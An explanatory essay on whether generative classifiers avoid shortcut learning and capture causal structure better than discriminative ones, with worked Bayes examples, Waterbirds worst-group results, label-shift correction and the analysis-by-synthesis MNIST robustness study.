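# Generative versus discriminative training as a route to causally structured models

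## What do generative and discriminative classifiers learn?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, and it learns to do this from labelled examples. A discriminative classifier learns to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then picks the class under which the input is most probable, allowing for how common each class is. To tell waterbirds from landbirds, a discriminative classifier needs only some reliable difference between the two sets of photographs, while a generative classifier has to model whole photographs of each, including the reeds and sky around a waterbird. Some researchers think modelling the whole input makes generative classifiers less likely to fail when conditions change, and some think it brings them closer to capturing cause and effect.

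### Bayes' rule, with one bird

Write x for the input and y for the label. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the class-conditional likelihood: the probability (or, for continuous data, the density) of the input assuming a particular class. It also needs p(y), the frequency of each class before anyone looks at the input. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability of the label:

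p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so to compare classes it is enough to compare the products p(x|y) p(y).

Suppose that a quarter of a set of bird photographs show waterbirds and the rest show landbirds. Reduce each photograph to two facts: whether the feet look webbed, and whether the background is water or forest. The feet look webbed in 98% of the waterbird photographs and 1% of the landbird ones. Water lies behind 95% of the waterbirds, and forest behind 95% of the landbirds. Now a picture arrives of a bird with webbed feet in front of a forest. If the two facts are independent within each class, their probabilities multiply:

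p(x|waterbird) = 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

p(x|landbird) = 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

Multiplying by the class frequencies, 0.25 and 0.75, gives about 0.0123 for waterbird and 0.0071 for landbird. Waterbird has 63% of the total, so the classifier narrowly gets this bird right. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions are added: the feet count 4.6 for waterbird, the forest counts 2.9 against it and the rarity of waterbirds counts another 1.1 against it, which leaves about 0.5 in favour.

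The result depends on how reliable the feet are. Suppose they are often blurred, and look webbed in only 90% of waterbird photographs and in 10% of landbird ones. The same calculation then gives waterbird a probability of 14%, so the classifier chooses landbird because of the forest. A generative classifier can therefore rely on the background even though it models both features, because it weighs them by how consistently each one goes with the class.

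The method in this example is naive Bayes. Its discriminative counterpart is logistic regression, which also adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, call the two a generative-discriminative pair because they share one family of decision rules but differ in what fitting optimises. Naive Bayes calculates its weights from the frequencies of feet and backgrounds in each class. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to predict the labels, without estimating how often a gull appears in front of trees.

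### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The feet are a core feature, meaning that their relation to the label still holds when the data distribution changes. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training photographs but may stop doing so elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and works only as long as their correlation with the label lasts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard example, in which a network recognises cows on grassland but fails on cows at a beach because it had been using the grass. The paper also describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the network made reasonably good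 predictions while learning little about pneumonia.

Ordinary testing does not expose such rules. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each solve this task, both on the training images and on new images of the same kind. The network had learned location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer, and whether a feature counts as "core" likewise depends on which changes one has in mind. The background is a good feature for someone who will only ever photograph birds in their usual habitat.

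The bird example is also a real benchmark, called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another, showing either water (oceans and lakes) or forest (bamboo and broadleaf). According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of each class has its usual background in the training data, while in the validation and test data each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

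### What an average can hide

Label and background together define four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, only 56 show a waterbird on land. Here is an invented classifier that goes almost entirely by the background, tested on 1,000 photographs:

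| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 690 | 98.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 195 | 97.5% |
| Landbird on water | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90.0% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups, here 2.5%. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds came close to this when they stopped training early, with 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Trained to convergence, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The converged network classified every training image correctly, so it had fitted those 56 waterbirds without learning much that carried over to new ones. A similar gap appeared on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, where a network that predicted hair colour scored 94.8% on average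 and 41.1% on its worst group.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious feature in advance to define the groups, so it misses shortcuts that nobody has thought of. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) makes the original Waterbirds task harder in one version of its experiment by dropping the minority groups from training. Bird and background then match in every training image, so the labels alone are not enough to determine which of them matters.

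### Three ways for the data to change

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or demographic groups. In a subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in the training data, but in different proportions. Waterbirds is an example, with its four groups as the domains. In a domain shift, the test domains are new. In Camelyon17, for example, the training data are tissue slides from some hospitals, and the test slides come from a different hospital that stains and images tissue in its own way. Some datasets combine the two. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, the test images come from later years, and models must remain accurate in every region of the world.

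Label shift is a change in the class frequencies p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still in use during an outbreak. More patients are ill, but the illness looks the same on an X-ray. A generative classifier can adapt by replacing only p(y), which is one number per class. If the birdwatcher moves to a coast where three quarters of the birds are waterbirds, the probability that the webbed-footed bird in front of the forest is a waterbird rises from 63% to 94%.

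In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds pictured on land rises from 5% in training to 50% in the test set. This changes p(x|y), whereas label shift changes only p(y). A generative classifier that had modelled the training photographs perfectly would still have the wrong p(x|y) for the test set. Its easy adaptation to label shift is therefore no reason to expect it to resist a misleading background.

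### Effective robustness

Accuracy after a distribution shift is hard to compare between models whose accuracy differed before it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate after the shift, but it lost 14 percentage points while the first lost 5.

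Their remedy starts from a regularity. Plot many ordinary models with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under shift on the vertical one, rescale both axes suitably, and the points often fall close to a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that such a line accounted for 99.6% of the variance among 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested on a re-collected version of its test set. Effective robustness is a model's height above the line:

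ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model that starts at 80%, and 80% for one that starts at 90%. The model that fell from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has −4.

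A model can also get above the line by losing accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test. In one of the video tests of Taori and colleagues, networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations (tiny changes to an image, chosen to cause errors) were on average 6.7 points above the line. Yet on the same test, this training lowered the shifted accuracy of one common type of network by an average of 8.5 points.

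In-distribution accuracy sometimes barely predicts accuracy under distribution shift, which leaves hardly any trend line for measuring robustness. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% in-distribution accuracy whose accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out another problem, which is that when models learned from different datasets, their apparent robustness depends on which standard test set goes on the horizontal axis. This affects any comparison between a classifier trained on ImageNet and an image generator trained on much of the web.

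A benchmark on which accuracy under shift rises in line with in-distribution accuracy may not test for shortcuts. If it did, models that exploited spurious features would gain accuracy in-distribution and lose it under shift, and the line should bend or slope downwards. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted test sets of common benchmarks and found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the set, where higher in-distribution accuracy predicts lower accuracy under shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that most leading benchmarks still show the line and so probably do not test for spurious correlations. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noise can also reverse the slope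 when the data contain irrelevant features. A position above the line is evidence that a model behaves unusually under one particular shift, but it does not show that the model avoided a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is more direct evidence of that, where the groups are known.

### Why discriminative training became the default

Generative classifiers date back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. The classic argument against them is in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, where Vapnik (1999) advises anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Separating two classes requires only a boundary between them, and fully describing each class is a much more general problem that takes many more observations to get right. If each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own spread, the boundary computed from the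 two descriptions has n(n+3)/2 coefficients for n measurements. That is 5,150 for a hundred measurements, and about 19 billion for a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels. Ng and Jordan (2001) described a consensus that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable, but disputed it because naive Bayes sometimes did better when there were few examples. Xue and Titterington (2008) cautioned against extending that comparison to generative and discriminative classifiers in general. After 2012, when the image network AlexNet set off the spread of deep learning, neural classifiers were nearly all discriminative.

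The question has since reopened, partly because generative models have improved enough that modeling a whole photograph or a paragraph of text is no longer a hopeless intermediate step. Vapnik's advice also concerns accuracy on the distribution that supplied the data, and does not cover tests where the background no longer matches the bird. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that having to model the entire input, the old objection to generative classifiers, is an advantage because it means they must eventually learn the core features as well as the spurious ones. A discriminative classifier can do well in training on a few spurious features, and training then does little to make it learn more.

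Within the limits above, worst-group accuracy and effective robustness can test the claim that generative classifiers take fewer shortcuts. A stronger claim is that they take fewer shortcuts because they capture causal structure. On this view, the kind of bird causes the feet in the picture, so a model of p(x|y) runs from cause to effect. Good worst-group accuracy would not establish the stronger claim. The classifier in the worked example classified the webbed-footed bird correctly because the feet went with the class more consistently than the forest did. The sum it used contained no information about what causes what, and when the feet were blurred, the same sum favored the class associated with the forest.

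## Why expect a generative classifier to follow cause and effect?

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) made the causal case for generative classifiers using the example of a handwritten digit. When someone intends to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement that leaves an image on the paper. The intended digit is the label y, and it is the cause of the image x. A digit classifier therefore predicts a cause from its effect, which is called anticausal learning. Causal learning predicts an effect from its cause, as when a program predicts from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice a gene.

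Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, describe the cause more exactly as a state of the writer's brain. The label "7" is then a coarse summary of many such states, including those that produce a 7 with a dash through its stem. They acknowledge that even this description is highly idealised.

### Mechanisms and their inputs

The joint distribution of label and image can be written as p(y) p(x|y). This is the causal factorization, a product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes, because the label is the writer's intention, which has no cause within the model, and the intention causes the image. The rest of the argument assumes the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the parts of a causal factorization neither influence nor carry information about one another. People form a 7 in much the same way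 whether they are writing down prices or phone numbers, so p(x|y) should stay the same when p(y) changes. The posterior p(y|x) may change, because Bayes' rule computes it from both p(y) and p(x|y).

*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) illustrates the principle with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but air cools with height in much the same way in both, so a model of temperature given altitude should roughly carry over from one country to the other. A model of altitude given temperature should not, because a cold reading is better evidence of a high station in a country that has many high stations.

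Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that in an anticausal task it is generally better to model p(x|y) and then obtain p(y|x) through Bayes' rule, as a generative classifier does.

They add an example in which the causal direction is also the simpler one. Let x equal y plus independent noise, with both y and the noise uniformly distributed. Say y lies between 0 and 1 and the noise between −0.25 and 0.25. In the forward direction, from y to x, the average x for a given y is y. In the backward direction, the average y for a given x follows a line with two bends. It equals x in the middle of the range, but at x = 0, y must lie between 0 and 0.25, so it averages 0.125. If y is restricted to the range from 0 to 0.5, the forward rule stays the same, but the backward rule loses its bends, and the average y at x = 0.5 drops from 0.5 to 0.375.

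The forward and backward rules don't always differ in shape. If y and the noise were both bell-shaped (Gaussian), both rules would be straight lines. But the slope of the backward line would still depend on how widely y is spread, so the backward rule would have to change with p(y).

### What unlabelled data can add

Schölkopf and colleagues also used the principle to predict when unlabelled data would help in semi-supervised learning, where a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled inputs provide information only about p(x). If x causes y, p(x) is the distribution of the cause, so by the principle it contains no information about the mechanism p(y|x), and the unlabelled data don't help. If y causes x, p(x) is the sum over classes of p(y) p(x|y), so it contains some information about the mechanism p(x|y). For example, unlabelled digits tend to form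 clusters, and the gaps between clusters suggest where the class boundaries should go.

To check this, they sorted datasets from three published studies by causal direction and compared the results. In the first, a benchmark of eight datasets with 100 labelled examples each, unlabelled data did not significantly improve accuracy on the one causal dataset but helped on most of the others. The second study covered 26 datasets and used self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled examples itself and then learns from them. Self-training brought no significant gain on the three causal datasets but helped on several of the others. In the third study, where the task was to predict numbers instead of classes, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

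This is suggestive evidence from a small sample. They describe their sorting of the classification datasets as subjective, and only four of those datasets counted as causal. The p-value of 0.0156 is the smallest their test can give for seven datasets, all of which improved. For the classification tasks, they also grouped anticausal datasets with confounded ones, where a hidden common cause links a feature to the label, so a benefit from unlabelled data does not show that the label caused the input.

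Theory has since supported the prediction under stronger assumptions. *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner knows the form of the distributions and only has to estimate their parameters. In anticausal learning, the excess loss over the best possible predictor then typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples, whereas in causal learning the unlabelled examples don't help. Many real tasks mix the two, such as predicting a disease from both risk factors and symptoms. For these, *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) argues that the useful information lies in how the symptoms vary given the risk factors. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) mentions similar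 findings for language. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) cites a large comparison in which well-tuned supervised models often did as well as semi-supervised ones. In the same comparison, unlabelled data could do harm if their class proportions differed from those of the labelled data.

All of this concerns whether causal direction has a detectable effect on data. None of the three studies behind the meta-analysis tested whether generative classifiers perform better than discriminative ones when conditions change.

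### When only the class frequencies change

The case in which the argument does succeed is label shift. Take a smudged digit that might be a 7 or a 1, and suppose that its likelihood is 0.3 under the first class and 0.1 under the second. If the two digits are equally common, the probability of a 7 is

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 75%

Now the classifier moves to a new set of documents in which only 10% of these digits are 7s:

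0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

The same smudge is now probably a 1, although nobody's handwriting has changed. A generative classifier needs only the new class frequencies to update its answer. A discriminative classifier that learned to answer 75% will keep giving that answer, which is now wrong, until someone corrects it.

The correction is easy, though, and doesn't require a model of p(x|y). The new frequency divided by the old is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for 7s and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for 1s. Multiplying the old answers of 75% and 25% by these ratios gives 0.15 and 0.45, and dividing each by their sum gives corrected answers of 25% for a 7 and 75% for a 1.

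Lipton and colleagues showed how to find the weights when the new class frequencies are unknown. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the 7s and 20% of the 1s as "7" on held-out training data, and labels 26% of the digits as "7" in the new, unlabelled documents. If q is the new share of 7s, then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.26, so q = 0.1. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, as long as the equations have a unique solution and every class in the new data also occurred in training. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier, weighting each example by the new share of its class divided by that class's share in the training data. Some earlier methods required an explicit estimate of p(x|y), which they note may not be feasible for data with many dimensions, such as images. So even where the causal argument holds in full, a discriminative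 classifier can match the convenience it gives a generative one.

Label shift causes more trouble for methods that look for a single predictor to use everywhere. Invariant risk minimization, for example, looks for features on which the same predictor is best in every training environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that in an anticausal task the right p(y|x) differs between environments whenever the class frequencies do, even if p(x|y) is stable. Strict invariance can then prevent the classifier from adapting to those frequencies.

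### The forest behind the bird

So far, the label has caused everything in the image that matters. In a photograph of a bird, however, the species accounts for the feet and the bill but does not produce the background. Waterbirds and water often appear together in photographs because of where the birds live, where photographers go and which pictures end up in a collection.

Write b for the background. The likelihood of a photograph is then a sum over the possible backgrounds:

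p(x|y) = Σ_b p(b|y) p(x|y,b)

The term p(x|y,b) describes how a given kind of bird in front of a given background produces a picture, and it may well be a stable mechanism. The term p(b|y) is the share of each class's photographs that have each background, which depends on who collected the photographs and where. A change in p(b|y) therefore changes p(x|y).

The harder of the two birds in the worked example is in front of a forest and has blurred feet that look webbed. With 5% of waterbirds pictured on land, the correct probability that it was a waterbird was 14%. If photographers now picture each kind of bird equally often against the two backgrounds, the forest no longer counts either way, and the correct probability rises to 75%. Waterbirds still make up a quarter of the photographs, so p(y) has not changed, and even a perfect model of the old photographs would still give 14%. The method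 of Lipton and colleagues does not help either, because it assumes that the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same, and a change of background alters them.

Schölkopf and colleagues do not claim to cover this case. They assume there are no hidden common causes. They also mention, citing Storkey, that p(y) and p(x|y) can both change if the datasets differ in the value of a common cause, or if selection into the data depends on something that both cause and effect influence.

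Selection can do this even when the label causes the relevant part of the image. Castro and colleagues discuss skin lesions whose diagnosis comes from a biopsy. The cancer affects how the lesion looks, so the task is anticausal. But doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. The benign lesions in such a dataset are therefore suspicious-looking ones, and a model of p(x|benign) learned from them will be wrong for an ordinary patient's moles.

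*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) accordingly claims only that, in anticausal tasks, the part of the input unaffected by the spurious factor has a stable distribution given the label. The distribution of the rest can shift. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) considers families of distributions that differ only in how the label is related to a nuisance factor, such as the background of an image. The best model for one member of the family can do worse on another than a model that ignores the input.

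Schölkopf recalls that his interest in the subject came partly from a legend about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned the weather or the time of day. The weather, like the forest, is a background connected with the type of tank only through the way people collected the data. Knowing that tanks cause pictures of tanks would not have helped. A model would need some way to separate the tank's contribution to the picture from the weather's, and models with built-in causal graphs are meant to provide one.

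### Labels that come after the image

Researchers disagree about the direction of causation even for handwritten digits. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) contrasts the view of Schölkopf and colleagues, that the label causes the image, with the opposite view from a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues. On the second view, the image causes the label, because a classifier learns to predict what annotators wrote down after looking at the image. The stable mechanism is then p(y|x), and ordinary discriminative training should work quite well across environments.

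Under a test proposed by Castro and colleagues, an image causes its label if digitally editing the image before it is labelled could change the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, but it could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious". The photographs and the disease are the same in both cases, so the direction depends only on where the label came from. Outlines of brain tumours that radiologists draw on scans are also effects of the image. Labels taken from written radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan. Castro and colleagues say the direction is important when choosing between generative and discriminative models.

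Researchers who study mislabelled data have the same disagreement. According to *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Noisy-Label Learning via Direction-Agnostic EM Formulation* (2023), some methods assume that the true label generates the image and others that the image generates the label, and a method that always assumes the same direction may not suit every dataset.

People label most large photograph collections by looking at the pictures, so by the editing test the causal argument for generative classifiers does not apply to them. One could reply that the bird had a species before anyone photographed it, and that annotators only report it. If annotators are nearly always right, the two accounts describe almost the same data and differ only over ambiguous images. When an image is a thousand times as likely under one class as under the other, the posterior for the favoured class is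 99.9% if the classes are equally common, and still 99.1% if that class falls to 10%. For the smudged digit, the same change took the posterior from 75% to 25%. The right direction therefore depends partly on what the classifier is for. An annotator who goes by appearance alone might call that smudge a 7 three times out of four however rare 7s became, so a classifier meant to predict annotations should stay at 75%, while one meant to recover what the writer intended should move to 25%.

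Li and colleagues argue that a generative classifier has to learn the core features because it must model the whole input. This argument does not depend on the direction of causation, so it could be right even where the causal argument fails.

### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

Kilbertus and colleagues describe searching through the possible causes as an ideal way to use a causal model in an anticausal task. To classify a picture of a cat, one could run a graphics program over a library of three-dimensional objects, seen from every angle, until a rendering matched the picture, and then return the object's name. If the program is the true causal model and the list of causes is finite, the search finds a valid cause whenever one exists. They conclude that adversarial perturbations could not fool such a search. For simplicity, they assume there is no confounding.

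Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a learned version, which they call analysis by synthesis. For each digit in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they trained a separate variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. At test time, the classifier tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent, rather than using the encoder, which is a neural network that an attacker could fool. Roughly speaking, it then picks the digit whose decoder comes closest to reproducing the image, with a penalty for unusual codes.

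They then ran many kinds of attack on this model and several others, including an attack designed specifically for this model. The table gives the median size of the smallest perturbation that changed a model's answer, so higher numbers mean greater robustness. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the overall change is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Overall change | Largest change to any pixel | Pixels changed |
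|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

On each measure, one of the two versions of analysis by synthesis scored highest, with almost no loss of accuracy. Successful perturbations also tended to make sense to people, producing images that looked partway between two digits. Schölkopf cites the result in support of the view that modelling the causal direction protects against adversarial attack.

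The model's robustness is weaker support than it looks, because much of it can be explained without cause and effect. The model assumes Gaussian pixel noise around the decoded image, so the log-likelihood falls with the squared distance between the input and the decoded image. Let d₇ be the distance from a picture of a 7 to the nearest image that the decoder for 7s can produce, and d₁ the distance to the nearest image from the decoder for 1s. A perturbation of size ε changes each distance by at most ε. Leaving aside the penalty for unusual codes, the answer cannot switch from 7 to 1 until ε reaches (d₁ − d₇)/2. If d₇ is 2 and d₁ is 6, no perturbation smaller than 2 can switch the answer. Schott and colleagues derived a fuller version of this bound, and for their model the guaranteed radius averaged 0.69. The guarantee comes from comparing distances, so it would hold just as well if the label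 had no causal effect on the image.

The other rows of the table support the same conclusion. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image and has no model of how digits arise, withstood larger overall changes than the ordinary network and slightly larger ones than the adversarially trained network. Rounding the pixels to black or white raised the ordinary network's resistance to small changes across many pixels from 0.08 to 0.34. Schott and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have had an unfair advantage, because its structure prevents attackers from computing the gradients that most strong attacks rely on. On small colour photographs, a preliminary version of the model reached only 54% accuracy.

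Most importantly, the experiment did not involve a spurious feature. The attacks altered individual images but left the relation between digits and their backgrounds as it was in training. If every 7 in the training set had had a grey background and every 1 a black one, the decoder for 7s would have learned to produce the grey background too, and a 7 on black would have been further from any image it could produce.

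## When should the two kinds of classifier differ at all?

If the 7s in the training data appear on grey, a decoder that learns to put 7s on grey describes the data correctly, and a discriminative classifier that relies on the background has also learned something true of it. A generative classifier models the joint distribution p(x,y), from which Bayes' rule gives p(y|x), the distribution that a discriminative classifier estimates. Perfect classifiers of the two kinds therefore give the same probabilities for every input that can occur in training, and they fail on the same ones when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

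### When the spurious feature is the better predictor

Take a collection with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. The feet point to the right class in 85% of the photographs of each kind, the background does so in 90%, and the two are independent within each class. On the logarithmic scale, the feet contribute ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 to the class they point to, and the background contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The exact probabilities are:

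| Feet | Background | Share of photographs | Probability of waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed | Water | 39% | 98% |
| Webbed | Forest | 11% | 39% |
| Not webbed | Water | 11% | 61% |
| Not webbed | Forest | 39% | 2% |

Naive Bayes gets these numbers by counting, and logistic regression gets them with weights of 1.73 and 2.20 if each feature is coded +1 for waterbird and −1 for landbird. Both classifiers follow the background whenever the two features conflict. They score 90% on the training distribution and 10% if the correlation reverses, so that the background matches the bird only 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the feet would score 85% in both cases. Worst-group accuracy would distinguish it from the first two even without a reversal, because they get every minority-group photograph wrong.

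Li and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers may favour the features that agree with the label most often, which they take to be the core features. In this example the background agrees most often, so a classifier that favoured such features would rely on the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs, so the bird's own features would have to agree with the label more than 95% of the time to outweigh it.

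Learning more core features does improve accuracy. If the bill also points to the right class 85% of the time, independently of the feet, the two cues together contribute 3.47 to the log-odds when they agree, which is enough to outweigh the background. Accuracy rises to 95% in training and 75% after the reversal. But a perfect discriminative classifier would also use the bill and gain just as much.

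### Four places for a difference to arise

Any advantage of generative classifiers must therefore come from finite data, misspecification, optimisation or behaviour outside the training distribution.

With finite data, a classifier can only estimate how reliable each feature is. In a sample of 20 photographs, there is about a 23% chance that the feet happen to match the class more often than the background does. Generative and discriminative methods use a sample differently, so they can learn different rules from the same 20 photographs.

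Misspecification is a mismatch between the form a model assumes and the true distribution. Suppose someone records the left and right foot as separate features, and the two always match. Naive Bayes assumes that they are independent within each class, so it counts the foot's weight of 1.73 twice. The feet then outweigh the background, 3.47 to 2.20, and the classifier's accuracy is 85% both before and after the reversal. Logistic regression can split the 1.73 between the two feet, so it still follows the background, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. Naive Bayes is more robust here only because its false assumption happens to add weight to the feet rather than the background. If someone recorded the background twice instead, naive Bayes would still follow the background, and when the foot and background conflicted it would give its answer a probability of 93%, although the correct probability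 is 61%.

Optimisation matters because training rarely reaches the best possible model, and the features a network has learned when training stops can depend on its objective.

Finally, the training distribution may not determine every answer. If it contains no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, a photograph with conflicting features has probability zero, and p(y|x) is undefined for it. Two classifiers can both fit the training distribution perfectly and disagree about such a photograph. Naive Bayes usually gives an answer anyway, because in practice it adds a small count to each feature value to avoid probabilities of zero. With 100 photographs per class and an added count of one, the background contributes ln(101) = 4.6 to the log-odds, so the classifier classifies the photograph by its background.

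### Naive Bayes needs fewer examples

The classical theory deals with finite data and misspecification. Ng and Jordan compared how fast naive Bayes and logistic regression approach their asymptotic errors, the error rates they would have with unlimited training data.

Logistic regression has an asymptotic error lower than or equal to that of naive Bayes. Both methods separate the classes with a linear boundary. In the version Ng and Jordan analyse, logistic regression directly minimises the number of training errors, so with enough data it finds the best linear boundary. Naive Bayes finds the boundary implied by its independence assumption. In the example with two feet, the asymptotic errors are 10% for logistic regression and 15% for naive Bayes.

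Naive Bayes may, however, get near its asymptotic error much sooner. With n yes-or-no features and two classes, it estimates 2n probabilities, each by counting. Each estimate's chance of being far off shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the chance that at least one estimate is far off, but a fixed number of extra examples offsets this, so the number needed grows with log n. By a standard bound, about 450 examples per class are enough to put every estimate for 100 features within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability, and about 680 are enough for 10,000 features. Logistic regression fits all its weights jointly, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to n in the worst case.

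Accurate estimates do not guarantee accurate predictions, because naive Bayes sums n terms and their small errors can accumulate. Ng and Jordan therefore need further assumptions to show that log n examples are enough. One sufficient condition is that a fixed share of the features are informative about the class and all features are independent within each class. The total is then rarely close enough to zero for small errors to change the prediction. But it is often close to zero for a photograph whose background and bird suggest different classes, as in the table above, where the margin is only 0.46.

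They tested the theory on 15 small datasets from a public repository, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. The tasks included telling handwritten 0s from 1s and predicting whether homes in an area of Boston cost more than the median. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random divisions into training and test data. Naive Bayes often did better with few training examples and logistic regression with more, a pattern they call two regimes. The cases where logistic regression did not catch up were mostly datasets too small to show what would happen with more examples. One dataset has only 24 examples.

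### When the generative model is correct

Efron (1975) studied the case in which the generative model is exactly right. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, and the two clouds have the same shape but different centres. The generative method, linear discriminant analysis, estimates the centres and the shared shape. Logistic regression converges to the same boundary, so Efron compared how quickly the two methods approach it as the training data grow. He measured their relative efficiency by the ratio of their excess errors (the errors above the unavoidable minimum) in large samples, and found that logistic regression was typically between half and two thirds as efficient as discriminant analysis.

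The efficiency depends on how far apart the classes are. Lee and Wang's *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* reprints Efron's figures and adds others for the support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin without modeling probabilities. The figures assume equally common classes and set the efficiency of discriminant analysis to 1.

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
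|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 0.872 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 0.541 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 0.290 |

Logistic regression needs about 1.6 times as many examples as discriminant analysis for the same excess error at a distance of 3, and almost three times as many at a distance of 4. Discriminant analysis uses every example to locate the centres. In logistic regression, an example far on the correct side of the boundary barely affects the weights, and most examples are like this when the classes are well separated. Other factors also affect efficiency. Lee and Wang found that a variant of the support vector machine with a squared penalty was slightly more efficient than logistic regression at every distance in the table.

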